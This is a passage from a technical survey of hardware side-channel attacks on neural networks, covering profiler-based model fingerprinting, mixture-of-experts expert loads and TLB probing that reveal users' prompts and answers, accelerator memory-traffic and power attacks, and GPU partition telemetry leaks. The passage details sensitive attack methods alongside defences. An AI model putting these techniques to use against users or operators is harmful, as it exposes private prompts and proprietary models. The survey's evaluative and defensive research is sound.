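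With kernel features, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 98.9% for 36 models in the 2023 study and 98.8% for 60 in the 2026 study, although a longer list of candidates should make identification harder. When repeated runs of the same model hardly vary, many more models can be added before their profiles overlap.

The 2023 recordings also come from a GPU that no other program was using. Another program would slow down some of the victim's kernels, which could affect the three best features in InferNet because they are all times. It wouldn't change the kernels' names or numbers, because the profiler records only the victim's program.

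### The choice of candidates

The classifier has to choose a public model from its list. Anwar and colleagues defend this by arguing that many companies now adapt a public model rather than design their own, so the secret is often which public model they started from. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues add that the public designs are among the best available, which gives companies a reason to use them.

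This is a fair defence for image models, and the test with retrained models supports it. But an attacker who identifies one of 60 equally likely models then learns only about 5.9 bits, and still doesn't have the retrained weights. A company with its own architecture has more to hide, and its model wouldn't be on the list.

There is much less evidence about language models. The main test included four language models, two sizes each of RoBERTa and XLM-R, none of which generates text as a chatbot does. The TensorFlow collection adds six more, including GPT-2 and one version of Gemma. The tests on retrained and pruned models and the comparison between frameworks used only image models.

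### What a sound test requires

*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle et al., 2026) reviews how side-channel researchers evaluate their attacks. Fayolle and colleagues checked 83 papers from leading security and computer architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024 for 19 flaws, such as missing error rates or unavailable code. The average paper had 5.72 of them, fully or in part. The review concerns attacks on caches and other hardware components, so not all of its criteria suit an attack through a profiler. It also judges each paper by what it claims, and doesn't fault a study of one chip for testing only that chip.

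Several of the criteria do apply to InferNet:

- **Hardware:** Fayolle and colleagues found that 17 of 82 papers tested a single platform, and they regard several chips of one generation as limited variety. InferNet has two GPUs from one generation, so it can't show whether recordings from a Turing GPU would help against a newer one.
- **Comparisons:** In 35 of the 52 papers to which this criterion applied, the comparison with earlier work was unfair, usually because it set raw numbers from different systems side by side. InferNet does the same when it ranks its 100% over 90 candidates above other papers' scores over 5 to 20, since those attackers had different access.
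- **Noise:** 51 of 81 papers measured resistance to noise only partly or not at all. For InferNet, the missing measurement is the accuracy while other programs use the GPU.
- **Classifier details:** 13 of the 25 papers that used a classifier left out some or all of its details. InferNet does well here, with a list of its features, its settings and the way it divides the data.

Fayolle and colleagues recommend rerunning the earlier attack under the same conditions for a fair comparison. For a summary-based attack, researchers could give DeepSniffer's recogniser the ordered kernels from the same runs.

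A stricter test would also keep whole conditions out of the training data instead of single profiles, by training on recordings from some GPUs, software versions and days and testing only on others. The researchers could also include networks from outside the list and let the classifier answer "none of these". A company could use the resulting score to estimate how likely an attacker is to identify its model without first copying its system.

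## Can counters reveal what a user asked a model?

Counter totals from a dense language model reveal little about a prompt except its length, but in a mixture-of-experts model the prompt's content also affects which parts of the network run. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used counts of GPU threads to infer which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned, with 99.8% accuracy when the prompts followed a known template.

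### Why the work depends on the text

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. The other experts don't run for that token, which saves computation. Ding and colleagues mostly studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model with 26 such layers. Each of these layers has 64 experts, and each token uses six of them.

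The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together before it writes its answer. An expert's load is the number of prompt tokens it processes. For example, a layer might have four experts, with the router picking two for each token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| treats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| asthma | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
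| **Expert load** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

If the user asks about anaemia instead, and the router sends that word to experts 1 and 4, the loads become 3, 3, 1 and 1. The total is eight in both cases because four tokens use two experts each. A counter that sums the work of all experts would show only the length of the prompt, so the attacker needs a separate count for each expert.

The loads don't show which token went to which expert, or the order of the tokens. If each token always went to the same experts, "asthma treats what?" would produce the same loads as the original question. In a real model, routing also depends on the preceding words, so reordering them would send some tokens to different experts, but the loads still wouldn't show the position of any word. The loads can reveal a prompt's topic much more easily than its wording.

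A 50-token prompt to DeepSeek-V2 Lite produces 300 assignments of tokens to experts in each layer. The attacker has 1,664 loads to compare across the whole model, one for each expert.

### Counting threads for each expert

The DeepSeek code that Ding and colleagues attacked collects the tokens for each expert and then runs the experts one after another. Each expert calls an activation function exactly once, and the GPU uses more threads for that function's kernel if the expert has more tokens. In the example, the activation kernel for expert 2 would use three times as many threads as the one for expert 4.

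Ding and colleagues read the thread counts with NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight. The counts matched the expert loads perfectly in the trace they published, and the correlation over the whole evaluation was 0.993.

The attacker gets one count per expert, in the order the experts run. An aggregate profile like the ones in InferNet would combine all calls to the activation kernel into one line and lose most of the information about the prompt.

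The code also skips any expert that has no tokens. If the attacker sees three activation kernels in a layer with four experts, any of the four could have been skipped, so the attacker has to work out which expert each count belongs to.

### How much the loads differ between illnesses

Before using any side channel, Ding and colleagues tested whether the loads depend on the topic. They added code to the model to record the loads and gave it 100 synthetic health prompts for each of several illnesses. For each expert, they compared the average loads for two illnesses with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation within each group. They counted a difference as significant if the test statistic was above 4.5, a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed for even one of 1,664 experts.

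Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia differed in 353 experts, or 21% of the total, while prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer differed in only 85, or 5%. Ding and colleagues conclude that more experts differ when the topics are further apart in meaning.

Two pairs of illnesses are weak evidence for that rule. The names "liver cancer" and "colon cancer" share a word, so part of the result may come from the tokens in the names rather than the meaning of the prompts. An attacker can use the difference in either case.

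### Inferring the illness from a prompt

To prepare the attack, Ding and colleagues ran 10,000 known prompts through the model and recorded the true expert loads with the added code. This took about an hour for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. They trained a small neural network on 8,000 of the recordings and tested it on the other 2,000. The network's task was to pick one of 116 illnesses, so random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time.

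Some prompts followed a template with blanks for the patient's age, gender, blood type, illness, insurance and latest bill. A language model wrote the others as free text using the same details. Short prompts averaged 50 tokens and long ones 150. The table shows how often the network correctly identified the illness from the true loads.

| Prompts | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 experts per layer) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
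|---|---|---|---|
| Short, known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Long, known template | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |
| Template not used in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

A template helps the attacker because most of the words are the same in every prompt, so nearly all the variation in the loads comes from the blanks. The network also did well on templates it had not seen, though all the templates are requests for medical advice that contain the same six details. Software that fills in a form and sends it to a model would produce prompts like these, while a question typed by a patient would be closer to the free text.

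Ding and colleagues write that short prompts are easier to attack because the private words make up a larger share of them. The results for template prompts on DeepSeek-V2 Lite fit this explanation, but in free text the illness was easier to identify from long prompts on both models with many experts. A longer description of an illness probably contains more words related to it, whereas a longer template mostly adds the same words to every prompt.

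TinyMixtral leaks much less. It has 12 layers with four experts each, so the attacker gets 48 loads instead of 1,664, and each expert handles a wider mixture of text.

All the figures in the table come from the recording code. When Ding and colleagues tested the side channel on short prompts with a known template, accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The thread counts follow the loads closely, so accuracy on free text would probably also stay near the 56.5% in the table, but they didn't report an end-to-end test on free text. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract applies to the easiest kind of prompt. Every prompt also contained one of the 116 illnesses, so this is another closed candidate set.

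Expert loads can also reveal information about images. Ding and colleagues gave photographs of 300 celebrities to DeepSeek-VL2, a model that accepts images, always with the same text prompt. From the recorded loads, a classifier named the right person 25.0% of the time and included the right person in its top five guesses 54.4% of the time. Random guessing would name the right person 0.33% of the time. The classifier had learned from other photographs of the same people, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could identify someone who wasn't in the training data.

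### Reconstructing the answer

The thread counts are of little use once the model starts generating output. It then processes one token at a time, so each of the six active experts in a layer has a load of one token. All six activation kernels should look alike, but the spy needs to find out which experts ran.

Ding and colleagues identified which experts a model was using through the GPU's TLB, the store of recent address translations. Their spy program cleared the TLB, let the model produce a token, then timed accesses to each expert's memory. A fast access suggested that the model had just used that expert. One TLB entry covers 32 MB, and neighbouring experts share some of these blocks, which causes mistakes. In one case, the spy wrongly added expert 61 when experts 60, 62 and 63 were active. Overall, it correctly identified 94.3% of the active experts.

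For models that run on a CPU, the researchers used two other channels. They estimated expert loads from how long each expert occupied the processor's caches. To find the active experts, they had the operating system move part of each expert out of main memory and checked which parts the model brought back. The 92.8% that the abstract reports for reconstructing responses comes from this second CPU channel, compared with 82.5% on the GPU.

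| Target | Recording code | CPU side channel | GPU side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in a short templated prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% (cache occupancy) | 99.8% (thread counts) |
| Tokens of the answer | 93.6% | 92.8% (memory paging) | 82.5% (TLB) |

So the counters revealed the topic of the prompt, while the finer channels revealed the text of the answer. At 82.5% accuracy, the spy gets more than one token in six wrong, and the mistakes can fall on the words that matter most. Even with exact records of the active experts, one reconstructed answer had 1989 instead of 1999, and another had nonsense in place of the Latin name of the house mouse.

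The reconstruction also depends on what the attacker trained on. With exact records, it recovered 93.6% of the tokens in general writing tasks after training on the same kind of text, but 67.8% after training on medical answers. Training on all three of the researchers' datasets raised the share to 92.6%, though the recordings took 193 hours.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied how much text an attacker could recover from a full record of the experts used for each token. They used gpt-oss-20b, which routes each token to four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. A network that decoded one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A second network, which decoded 32-token sequences and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text, identified 91.2%.

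A record of the expert choices at each layer can hold more than enough information to identify a token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the uncertainty in the expert choices at each layer, and their estimates add up to 206 bits per token. The true total is lower because the choices in different layers are related.

Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the record and did not measure a side channel. Their method can't simply replace the classifier in the counter attack, because the expert loads combine all the tokens of the prompt. It might improve the reconstruction of answers from the TLB, where the spy gets a separate set of experts for each token, but it would have to tolerate the spy's errors. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, they could still recover text,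 but less accurately.

### What the attacker must be allowed to read

The spy in the 2018 attacks could read only its own counts, but Ding and colleagues could see the victim's kernels in Nsight. Each kernel had a context ID identifying the program that launched it, so other programs on the GPU did not disturb the thread counts. The attack therefore needs nearly the same access as attaching a profiler to the victim.

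Ding and colleagues write that Nsight works without administrator rights. But NVIDIA has restricted the counters, so on many systems the spy may work only if an administrator has opened them to ordinary users. Ding and colleagues also describe an attacker in a neighbouring virtual machine, but they ran their experiments on one computer with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The results don't show that Nsight would record kernels from another virtual machine.

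The threat model also assumes that the spy and the victim share a model library. This matters most for the TLB channel, where the spy has to access the memory that holds the victim's experts. If each program loads its own copy of the model, the copies normally occupy different memory. In the other channel, the spy only reads thread counts, so a copy of the same model to practise on should be enough. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but a company's private model would be much harder to obtain.

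Noise affects the two GPU channels very differently. When three other programs ran the same model, the share of experts correctly identified through the TLB channel fell from 94.3% to 68.3%. The thread-count channel slowed the victim by 7.9% and the TLB channel by 5.0%, delays that an operator could easily mistake for ordinary load.

### Many users in one batch

The context ID distinguishes programs but not users whose prompts the same program processes together. Services often combine prompts into a batch to use the GPU efficiently. Each expert then receives tokens from every prompt in the batch, so its thread count reflects only the total across those prompts.

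Suppose a prompt about a certain illness sends five more tokens to an expert than an average prompt does, and the number of tokens each prompt sends there has a standard deviation of three. When the prompt runs alone, the difference is 1.7 standard deviations. In a batch of 16 unrelated prompts, the standard deviation of the total is 12, so the same difference is only 0.4 standard deviations. An attacker may still recover some signal by combining evidence from many experts, but it doesn't show which user sent the prompt.

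Batching hides less when users ask about similar things. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), a paper on faster routing, notes that tokens from similar text tend to use overlapping experts. A batch of questions to a cancer clinic's assistant could still produce a recognisable pattern of expert loads, even if no single question can be distinguished.

Processing different users' queries in the same batch can also leak prompts, without any hardware counter. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recovered a victim's whole prompt by placing their own queries in the same batch. The attack took about 100 queries per token on a two-layer version of Mixtral. It works on models in which the experts choose their tokens, because one user's tokens can then push out another's. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, by contrast, each token chooses its experts.

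### Fused kernels and several GPUs

The thread-count attack relies on software that runs a separate kernel for each expert. Faster software often uses fused kernels, which handle many experts in one launch. A fused kernel's thread count covers all the experts together, so in the four-expert example it would reflect eight assignments for either illness.

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *PolicySniff* that running experts separately made routing visible in timing. When they profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, its fused kernels issued the same launches at all 360 steps. Those steps occur while the model writes its answer, when the number of tokens is fixed anyway, so the finding doesn't show what a fused kernel reveals about a prompt. Identical launches could also take different amounts of time or displace different data from the cache.

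Large models often spread their experts over several GPUs, so a spy on one GPU sees only the loads of the experts stored there. *Communicate the Change* (2026) tested a system in which each of 32 GPUs held four of the 128 experts in a layer. On real text, the busiest GPU had about 2.2 times the average load. That figure doesn't measure how much the imbalance varies with the content of a single prompt.

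Timing the whole system would reveal even less about individual experts. All GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next (*GEM*, 2026), so the slowest GPU determines how long the layer takes. An observer who sees only that time learns roughly the load of the busiest GPU.

### Hiding the expert load

Developers already train many of these models to spread work evenly across the experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE both had this training and still leaked the illness. The training balances the load over large amounts of text, but any one prompt can still favour certain experts.

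Ding and colleagues suggest running the experts in random order, among other defences. In the four-expert example, the spy could still tell the two prompts apart, because it would see loads of 1, 2, 2 and 3 in some order for the asthma prompt and 1, 1, 3 and 3 in some order for the anaemia prompt. Random order removes much, but not all, of the information when there are many experts and many possible prompts.

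Padding gives every expert in a layer the same apparent load by adding dummy tokens. If every expert processes as many tokens as the busiest one, both example prompts produce a load of 3 on each of the four experts. The layer then processes 12 tokens' worth of work instead of eight, or 1.5 times as much.

*CipherGenome* (2026) measured this trade-off for a model that processes DNA sequences and sends the experts' work to outside servers. From 192 token counts alone, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. Padding to the busiest expert in each layer cut this to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many token slots. A stricter form removed the leak completely, with a 2.71× overhead. The system reads the counts directly, not through a GPU side channel, but the result confirms on very different data that the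 loads alone reveal information about the input. *CryptoMoE*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, also balances the loads to protect the routing when a model works on encrypted data.

Padding at the hardware level is pointless if an operator logs the same figures. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to protect records of expert selection as carefully as the text. Such records may also expose the model's owner, since *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that patterns of expert use act as fingerprints of the fine-tuning data.

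### Sparse attention

Balancing the experts doesn't help if another part of the model also adapts to the text. In sparse attention, a model compares each token with only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) showed in *SparLeak* that the choice of tokens leaks through the GPU's L2 cache and TLB. Their spy program ran on the same GPU with an ordinary user's permissions. On average, it inferred private attributes of a query, such as the type of illness, with 90.9% success and recovered answers with 87.3% success. The attacker had to know the fixed instructions the service places before every query.

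Counters would probably reveal much less here. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model always selects the top 10% of about 2,000 tokens. It reads roughly the same amount of data for a question about obesity as for one about asthma, but from different places in memory. The total number of bytes read would hardly change, so the spy has to find out which parts of memory the model used.

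## What leaks from accelerators other than GPUs?

Phones, cameras and data centres also run neural networks on specialised chips. These accelerators have fewer public counters than GPUs, but they move a predictable amount of data for each layer. In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh used this predictability to recover the structure of convolutional networks from an accelerator's memory traffic, even when encryption hid the data. Far less research covers what an ordinary program can read from such a chip.

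### How these accelerators differ

Many phones contain a neural processing unit (NPU), such as Apple's Neural Engine. Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs) for data centres and a small version, the Edge TPU, for devices. Developers can also build their own accelerator designs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) describes accelerators in which each arithmetic unit has its own small memory and can pass data directly to its neighbour, whereas a GPU's arithmetic units get their data from the caches and memory. The accelerator loads one layer's inputs and weights into an on-chip buffer, computes the layer, writes the outputs to main memory and starts the next layer. A fixed plan, called the dataflow,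 determines which unit does which multiplication in each clock cycle.

*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a reverse-engineering study, found that Apple's Neural Engine also follows a fixed schedule. Software compiles a network into a fixed program in advance, and the engine runs one job at a time. A spy therefore can't run its own work alongside the victim's, as it can on a GPU. But the fixed schedule also removes some of the variation that makes GPU readings noisy, which should help anyone who can observe the chip from outside.

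### Finding where each layer begins

Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain Hua, Zhang and Suh's method step by step in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker is a user who runs the victim's model on their own hardware and knows the network's input and output. As in *DeepSniffer*, they can see the address of every memory read and write but don't need the data. They also know when each access happens.

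Each layer has to read what the previous layer wrote. Suppose the chip writes to addresses 5,001 to 6,000 and then reads address 5,001 for the first time. That read marks the start of the next layer. If each value takes one address, the finished layer had 1,000 outputs. The attacker also counts the addresses the layer read its weights from, which are in a separate area of memory.

### From region sizes to a layer's shape

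The input to a convolution is a stack of square grids, w_in values wide and d_in grids deep. Each filter is f values wide and as deep as the input, and each produces one grid of the output. An output that is w_out wide and d_out deep therefore needs d_out filters. This gives three equations for the sizes that the attacker has counted:

- input size = w_in² × d_in
- output size = w_out² × d_out
- number of weights = f² × d_in × d_out

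A fourth equation links the widths. If the filter moves s values at a time (the stride) and the chip adds p zeros at each edge (the padding), the result is (w_in − f + 2p)/s + 1 values wide. Many networks then shrink each grid by combining neighbouring values (pooling). The chip writes the output after pooling, so the attacker doesn't see the earlier width.

For example, an attacker examining the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, knows from the first layer that the input is 27 wide and 96 deep. They count 43,264 outputs and 614,400 weights.

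Dividing the weights by the input depth gives f² × d_out = 6,400. The output equation gives w_out² × d_out = 43,264. Dividing the second equation by the first gives w_out²/f² = 6.76, so the output is 2.6 times as wide as the filter. Both widths are whole numbers, so f must be a multiple of 5. Liu and colleagues also assume that a filter is at most half as wide as the input, which limits f to 13.5 here, so f must be 5 or 10.

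| Filter width | Output width × depth | Settings that fit | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 × 256 | Stride 1, padding 2, then pooling from 27 to 13 | 448 million |
| 5 | 13 × 256 | Stride 2, padding 1, no pooling | 104 million |
| 10 | 26 × 64 | Stride 1, padding 4, no pooling | 415 million |

The first row is correct. Hua, Zhang and Suh also used execution time, according to Weerasena and Mishra. This could rule out the second row, which needs less than a quarter of the multiplications. The first and third rows differ by only about 7%, which may be too little to tell them apart.

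A wrong choice doesn't always cause a contradiction in the next layer either. AlexNet's third convolution has 884,736 weights and 64,896 outputs. Its real filter is 3 wide, but a filter 6 wide also fits these counts if the attacker wrongly believes that the input is 26 wide and 64 deep. Both versions produce an output 13 wide and 384 deep, so the attacker can't use later layers to tell them apart.

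Finally, the attacker trains every remaining candidate and keeps the most accurate one, which requires suitable training data. Weerasena and Mishra report that 24 candidates remained for AlexNet. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on four smaller networks with four to eight layers and found one to eight candidates for each. The seven-layer network had only one candidate, so a deeper network isn't always harder to recover.

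Recording the memory traffic may be harder than inferring a neural network's structure from it. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, points out that Hua, Zhang and Suh built their own accelerator and recorded its memory accesses with a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit. Their experiment shows that the traffic reveals the network's structure, but not that an attacker could easily record that traffic on a commercial chip.

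Hua, Zhang and Suh also attacked the weights. They could do this because their accelerator left zeros out of its memory traffic, so the number of writes depended on the computed values as well as the layer's shape. The attacker had to control the threshold below which the chip dropped a value, a requirement that Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Which steps need addresses

The three size equations need only counts, so an attacker who has separate totals of the values read and written for each layer could often solve them without seeing any addresses. In the example, the chip reads 684,384 values. Subtracting the previous layer's 69,984 outputs leaves the 614,400 weights.

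The subtraction works only if the chip reads each value once. When a layer doesn't fit in the on-chip buffer, the chip may reread some data, which raises the total but not the number of different addresses. The subtraction also fails if a layer takes its input from anything other than the previous layer, as in networks with branches. An attacker who could see the addresses would be able to detect both cases.

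Hua, Zhang and Suh's method always requires addresses to find the boundaries between layers. An attacker with only a traffic counter would need another sign that a layer had ended, such as a pause or a change in the rate of traffic. A total for the whole run gives only the sum over all layers, which leaves far too many possibilities to identify an unknown network.

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that makes the boundaries between layers harder to find. The chip shuffles the addresses it uses around the start of each layer and adds dummy accesses, so the attacker has to consider many possible boundaries. This has less overhead than oblivious RAM, a general method of hiding access patterns in which the number of accesses needed to reach one address grows with the size of the memory.

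Weerasena and Mishra instead use the dataflow to reduce the number of candidates. In one of their examples, four arithmetic units compute four neighbouring outputs. With a stride of 1, the units need four input values for the first weight but only one new value for the second, because they pass the other three between them. With a stride of 2, all four would need new values. The number of reads therefore reveals the stride, which the sizes of the memory regions do not determine.

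One paper reports an attack that fully recovered the structures of AlexNet and three other networks. The attacker listens in on the hardware's internal connections, which requires much greater access than any ordinary program has. The paper warns that someone in the supply chain could gain that access by adding a hidden circuit.

### Measuring contention for shared memory

On many small devices, the CPU, GPU and neural accelerator sit on one chip and share main memory, so a program on the CPU can detect when another processor is using the memory heavily. *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks on Shared Memory* (Cieslewicz, 2022), a master's thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, uses this effect to attack neural networks on NVIDIA's Xavier AGX, a computer for robots and similar machines.

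The spy repeatedly copies one array to another and times each copy. When a layer of the victim's network needs a lot of data, the copy takes longer. The arrays must be too large for the CPU's caches, or the copies would never reach the shared memory. In tests on the Xavier, arrays of about 12 MB worked best. Each copy then moves 24 MB, counting reads and writes, and takes about half a millisecond at 50 GB per second. Larger arrays would give fewer readings per run.

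Cieslewicz used speech-recognition methods to convert the readings into a sequence of layers, much as Hu and colleagues did in *DeepSniffer*. On average, the attack got 5% of layers wrong. However, it distinguished only convolution and pooling layers, which is easier than telling apart all the layer types in a modern network. It also recovered the order of the layers but not their dimensions.

The spy runs as an ordinary program, without hardware counters or access to the GPU. But to reduce noise, Cieslewicz reserved CPU cores so that the operating system would not schedule other work on them, which ordinary apps usually can't do. The thesis describes reserving cores as optional, but the 5% figure comes from a set-up that did so.

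The victim in these tests ran on the Xavier's GPU, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural accelerators. An NPU that uses the same memory should also slow the copies if its work doesn't fit into its on-chip buffer. *EXAM* (2025) also demonstrates a channel from GPU to CPU, through the large cache they share on Apple's M1.

### Fingerprints in the clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency can also reveal which neural network it is running. Many processors use dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), which raises their frequency and voltage when they are busy and lowers them again to save power. In *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services*, Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) recorded the frequency of a CPU while it answered requests with a neural network.

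They applied a controlled load to the service to make the differences clearer. Suppose one network takes 10 milliseconds per request and another takes 40. At 20 requests a second, the first keeps the processor busy 20% of the time and the second 80%, so the frequency is likely to differ.

A classifier then identified the victim's network from a closed set of 12. Its average accuracy was 98.7% on an Arm Cortex-A72 and 92.4% on a Cortex-A57, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The attacker needs no physical access but must be able to read the CPU's frequency and send requests to the service.

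Malan and colleagues tested CPUs, and their method may not transfer to every accelerator. When Bryngelson ran 56,527 jobs in a row on the Neural Engine, the driver set the power state once at the start and never changed it. The engine's power draw still depended on the network, rising from 779 to 1,429 milliwatts as a layer's channels filled more of the engine's compute clusters. A power reading could therefore carry information about a layer's width even where the frequency carries little.

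### What software can measure on the Neural Engine

Bryngelson also tested directly whether one program can detect another on an NPU. Programs that use the Neural Engine wait in a single queue. On an M1, a spy program repeatedly ran a tiny matrix multiplication. Each run took 153 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and about 355 microseconds when a second program kept it busy.

The delay shows that the engine is in use but reveals little about the work. When Bryngelson made the other program's jobs about 64 times larger, the spy's time rose only from 333 to 395 microseconds. A spy can't measure single operations this way, but it can learn when, and for roughly what fraction of the time, another program uses the engine, which might reveal when a phone processes speech or an image.

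Bryngelson estimates that two cooperating programs could send 20 to 50 bits a second through this delay, since the spy could detect pulses as short as 20 milliseconds. In the test with a 16-bit message, however, the sender sent only 2.5 bits a second, and the receiver got two of the bits wrong.

The engine has 24 hardware counters for each unit of work, covering stalls, data movement and energy. Ordinary programs can't read them, because the system won't load a program that switches them on. Totals for the whole engine are still readable: the bytes it reads from and writes to memory, its energy use and the time it spends in each clock state.

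These totals could be useful to an attacker who is allowed to read them. The compiler can combine a whole network into one program, so readings before and after a run would give one traffic total for the network. That isn't enough to solve the layer equations, but an attacker might be able to use it to distinguish networks on a list. Bryngelson's timing test doesn't address this possibility.

### Attacks that measure power

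Most other attacks on dedicated accelerators use detailed power or electromagnetic measurements. Gupta and colleagues studied NVDLA, an open-source accelerator that NVIDIA includes in its Jetson Xavier products. They put its smallest version on an FPGA board designed for such measurements and ran LeNet, a small image-recognition network. NVDLA has separate units for convolution, activation and pooling, and they could recognise the layers in the power trace. They recovered parameters such as filter sizes with more than 95% accuracy, but the attack required physical access.

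*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) reports that the MERCURY attack remotely recorded voltage fluctuations on an off-the-shelf NVIDIA accelerator, without a probe, and recovered the network's structure with an error rate below 1%. The attack used a series of voltage readings taken during the run, which contains much more detail than an average power figure.

There is also some evidence that total execution time alone can reveal which model an accelerator is running. According to Gupta and colleagues, Won and colleagues used execution times to determine which ResNet or VGG model was running on Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a small accelerator that plugs into a computer. The method recognises only models that the attacker has timed in advance.

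On an FPGA, two tenants' circuits can share a power supply, so one tenant can build a sensor that detects voltage changes caused by the other. Mohammadi and colleagues list several attacks of this kind that recovered a network's input images, which can't be recovered from totals of bytes and operations. Meyers (2026) also demonstrates power attacks on realistic FPGA accelerators, and finds that the same signals can help operators monitor whether an accelerator is working safely.

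Amazon's cloud customers don't yet face the shared-FPGA version of this attack. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) notes that Amazon's F1 and F2 services give each FPGA to a single tenant. The study's test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers slowed the victim's clock relative to the sensor, assumed the two were synchronised and had no other tenants adding noise.

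### TPUs and other data-centre chips

Most public evidence on leakage from Google's TPUs concerns the small Edge TPU. In 2025, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues published *TPUXtract*, a framework for extracting a neural network's hyperparameters. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs already in use. Results from a small device that an attacker can hold and measure are weak evidence of what one cloud customer could learn about another.

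Studies that use counters, memory figures or utilisation readings to attack a data-centre TPU are hard to find, and so are tests like Bryngelson's on other companies' phone NPUs. None of the attacks described above targets Amazon's Trainium or Inferentia chips or Intel's Gaudi. The scarcity of studies is weak evidence that the chips are safe, because outside researchers can't easily attach instruments to hardware they only rent. As on a GPU, the work these chips do depends on the network's architecture, which is the basic cause of the leak.

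Researchers could first test for leakage without a probe by running known networks on a rented accelerator, recording every figure a customer can read, and checking whether a classifier can tell the networks apart. A second test would have to check whether any of those figures change when another customer's network is running.

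## Does dividing a GPU between tenants stop the leak?

If cloud tenants use separate MIG instances, a spy can't compete with a victim for multiprocessors or L2 cache. But the instances still share other parts of the machine, and researchers have used those shared parts to recognise which language model a victim is running and to estimate how many tokens it processed. Some of the attacks depend on figures that the driver reports to ordinary users, while others rely only on measured delays.

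### What MIG separates and what the instances still share

According to *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), MIG also gives each instance its own copy engines, which move data between main memory and the GPU, and its own engines for decoding video and images. Under MPS, programs share these engines, and NVML reports how busy they are.

In an attack by Miao and colleagues, a spy program read the video decoder's utilisation five times a second for a minute and identified, with 89.2% accuracy, which of 40 video-heavy websites a browser had open. Free-memory readings gave 93.0% accuracy on the same sites, and a classifier that combined both readings reached 98.3%. The researchers present the decoder attack for MPS only. Under MIG, the spy and the victim would use different decoders.

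The instances still have several things in common:

- the PCIe bus, which connects the whole GPU to the CPU and main memory
- the card's power supply and cooling, and the sensors that measure them
- the driver, if the tenants run in containers on one operating system
- the last level of the TLB, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2023, according to *PAGE404*
- on NVIDIA's GH200, the hardware that decides which pages to move from main memory to GPU memory

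Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven instances and timed copies over the bus from main memory to one instance while other instances also copied. The time rose almost linearly with the number of instances copying, so one tenant's transfers slow down another's.

### Reading the whole card's telemetry

Even under MIG, NVML can report figures for the whole card. Miao and colleagues used the card's bus traffic. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used power and temperature, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used power alone. None of these attacks needs administrator rights.

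| Source | Time between readings | What the spy had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 20 ms | One of 12 language models | 93.75% correct |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | About 140 ms | One of four families, from eight language models | 89% correct on average |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | About 140 ms | One of four families, from eight image models | 84.75% correct on average |
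| Fu and colleagues, recurrent state only | 20 ms | The ages of 60 fictional authors | Average error of 7.8 years |
| Fu and colleagues, complete conversations | 20 ms | The ages of the same 60 authors | Average error of 9.6 years |

### Recognising a model from its bus traffic

The victim in Miao and colleagues' test used weight offloading, in which a program keeps some of a model's weights in main memory and copies them to the GPU when it needs them. Models differ in how many weights they have and how often they reuse them, so their traffic on the bus to the GPU also differs. Suppose a program keeps all 16 GB of a model's weights in main memory, and the bus carries 20 GB a second. Copying the weights takes 0.8 seconds, long enough for 40 readings at one every 20 milliseconds, and the program repeats the copy for every token it generates. With 8 GB of weights, each copy would span 20 readings.

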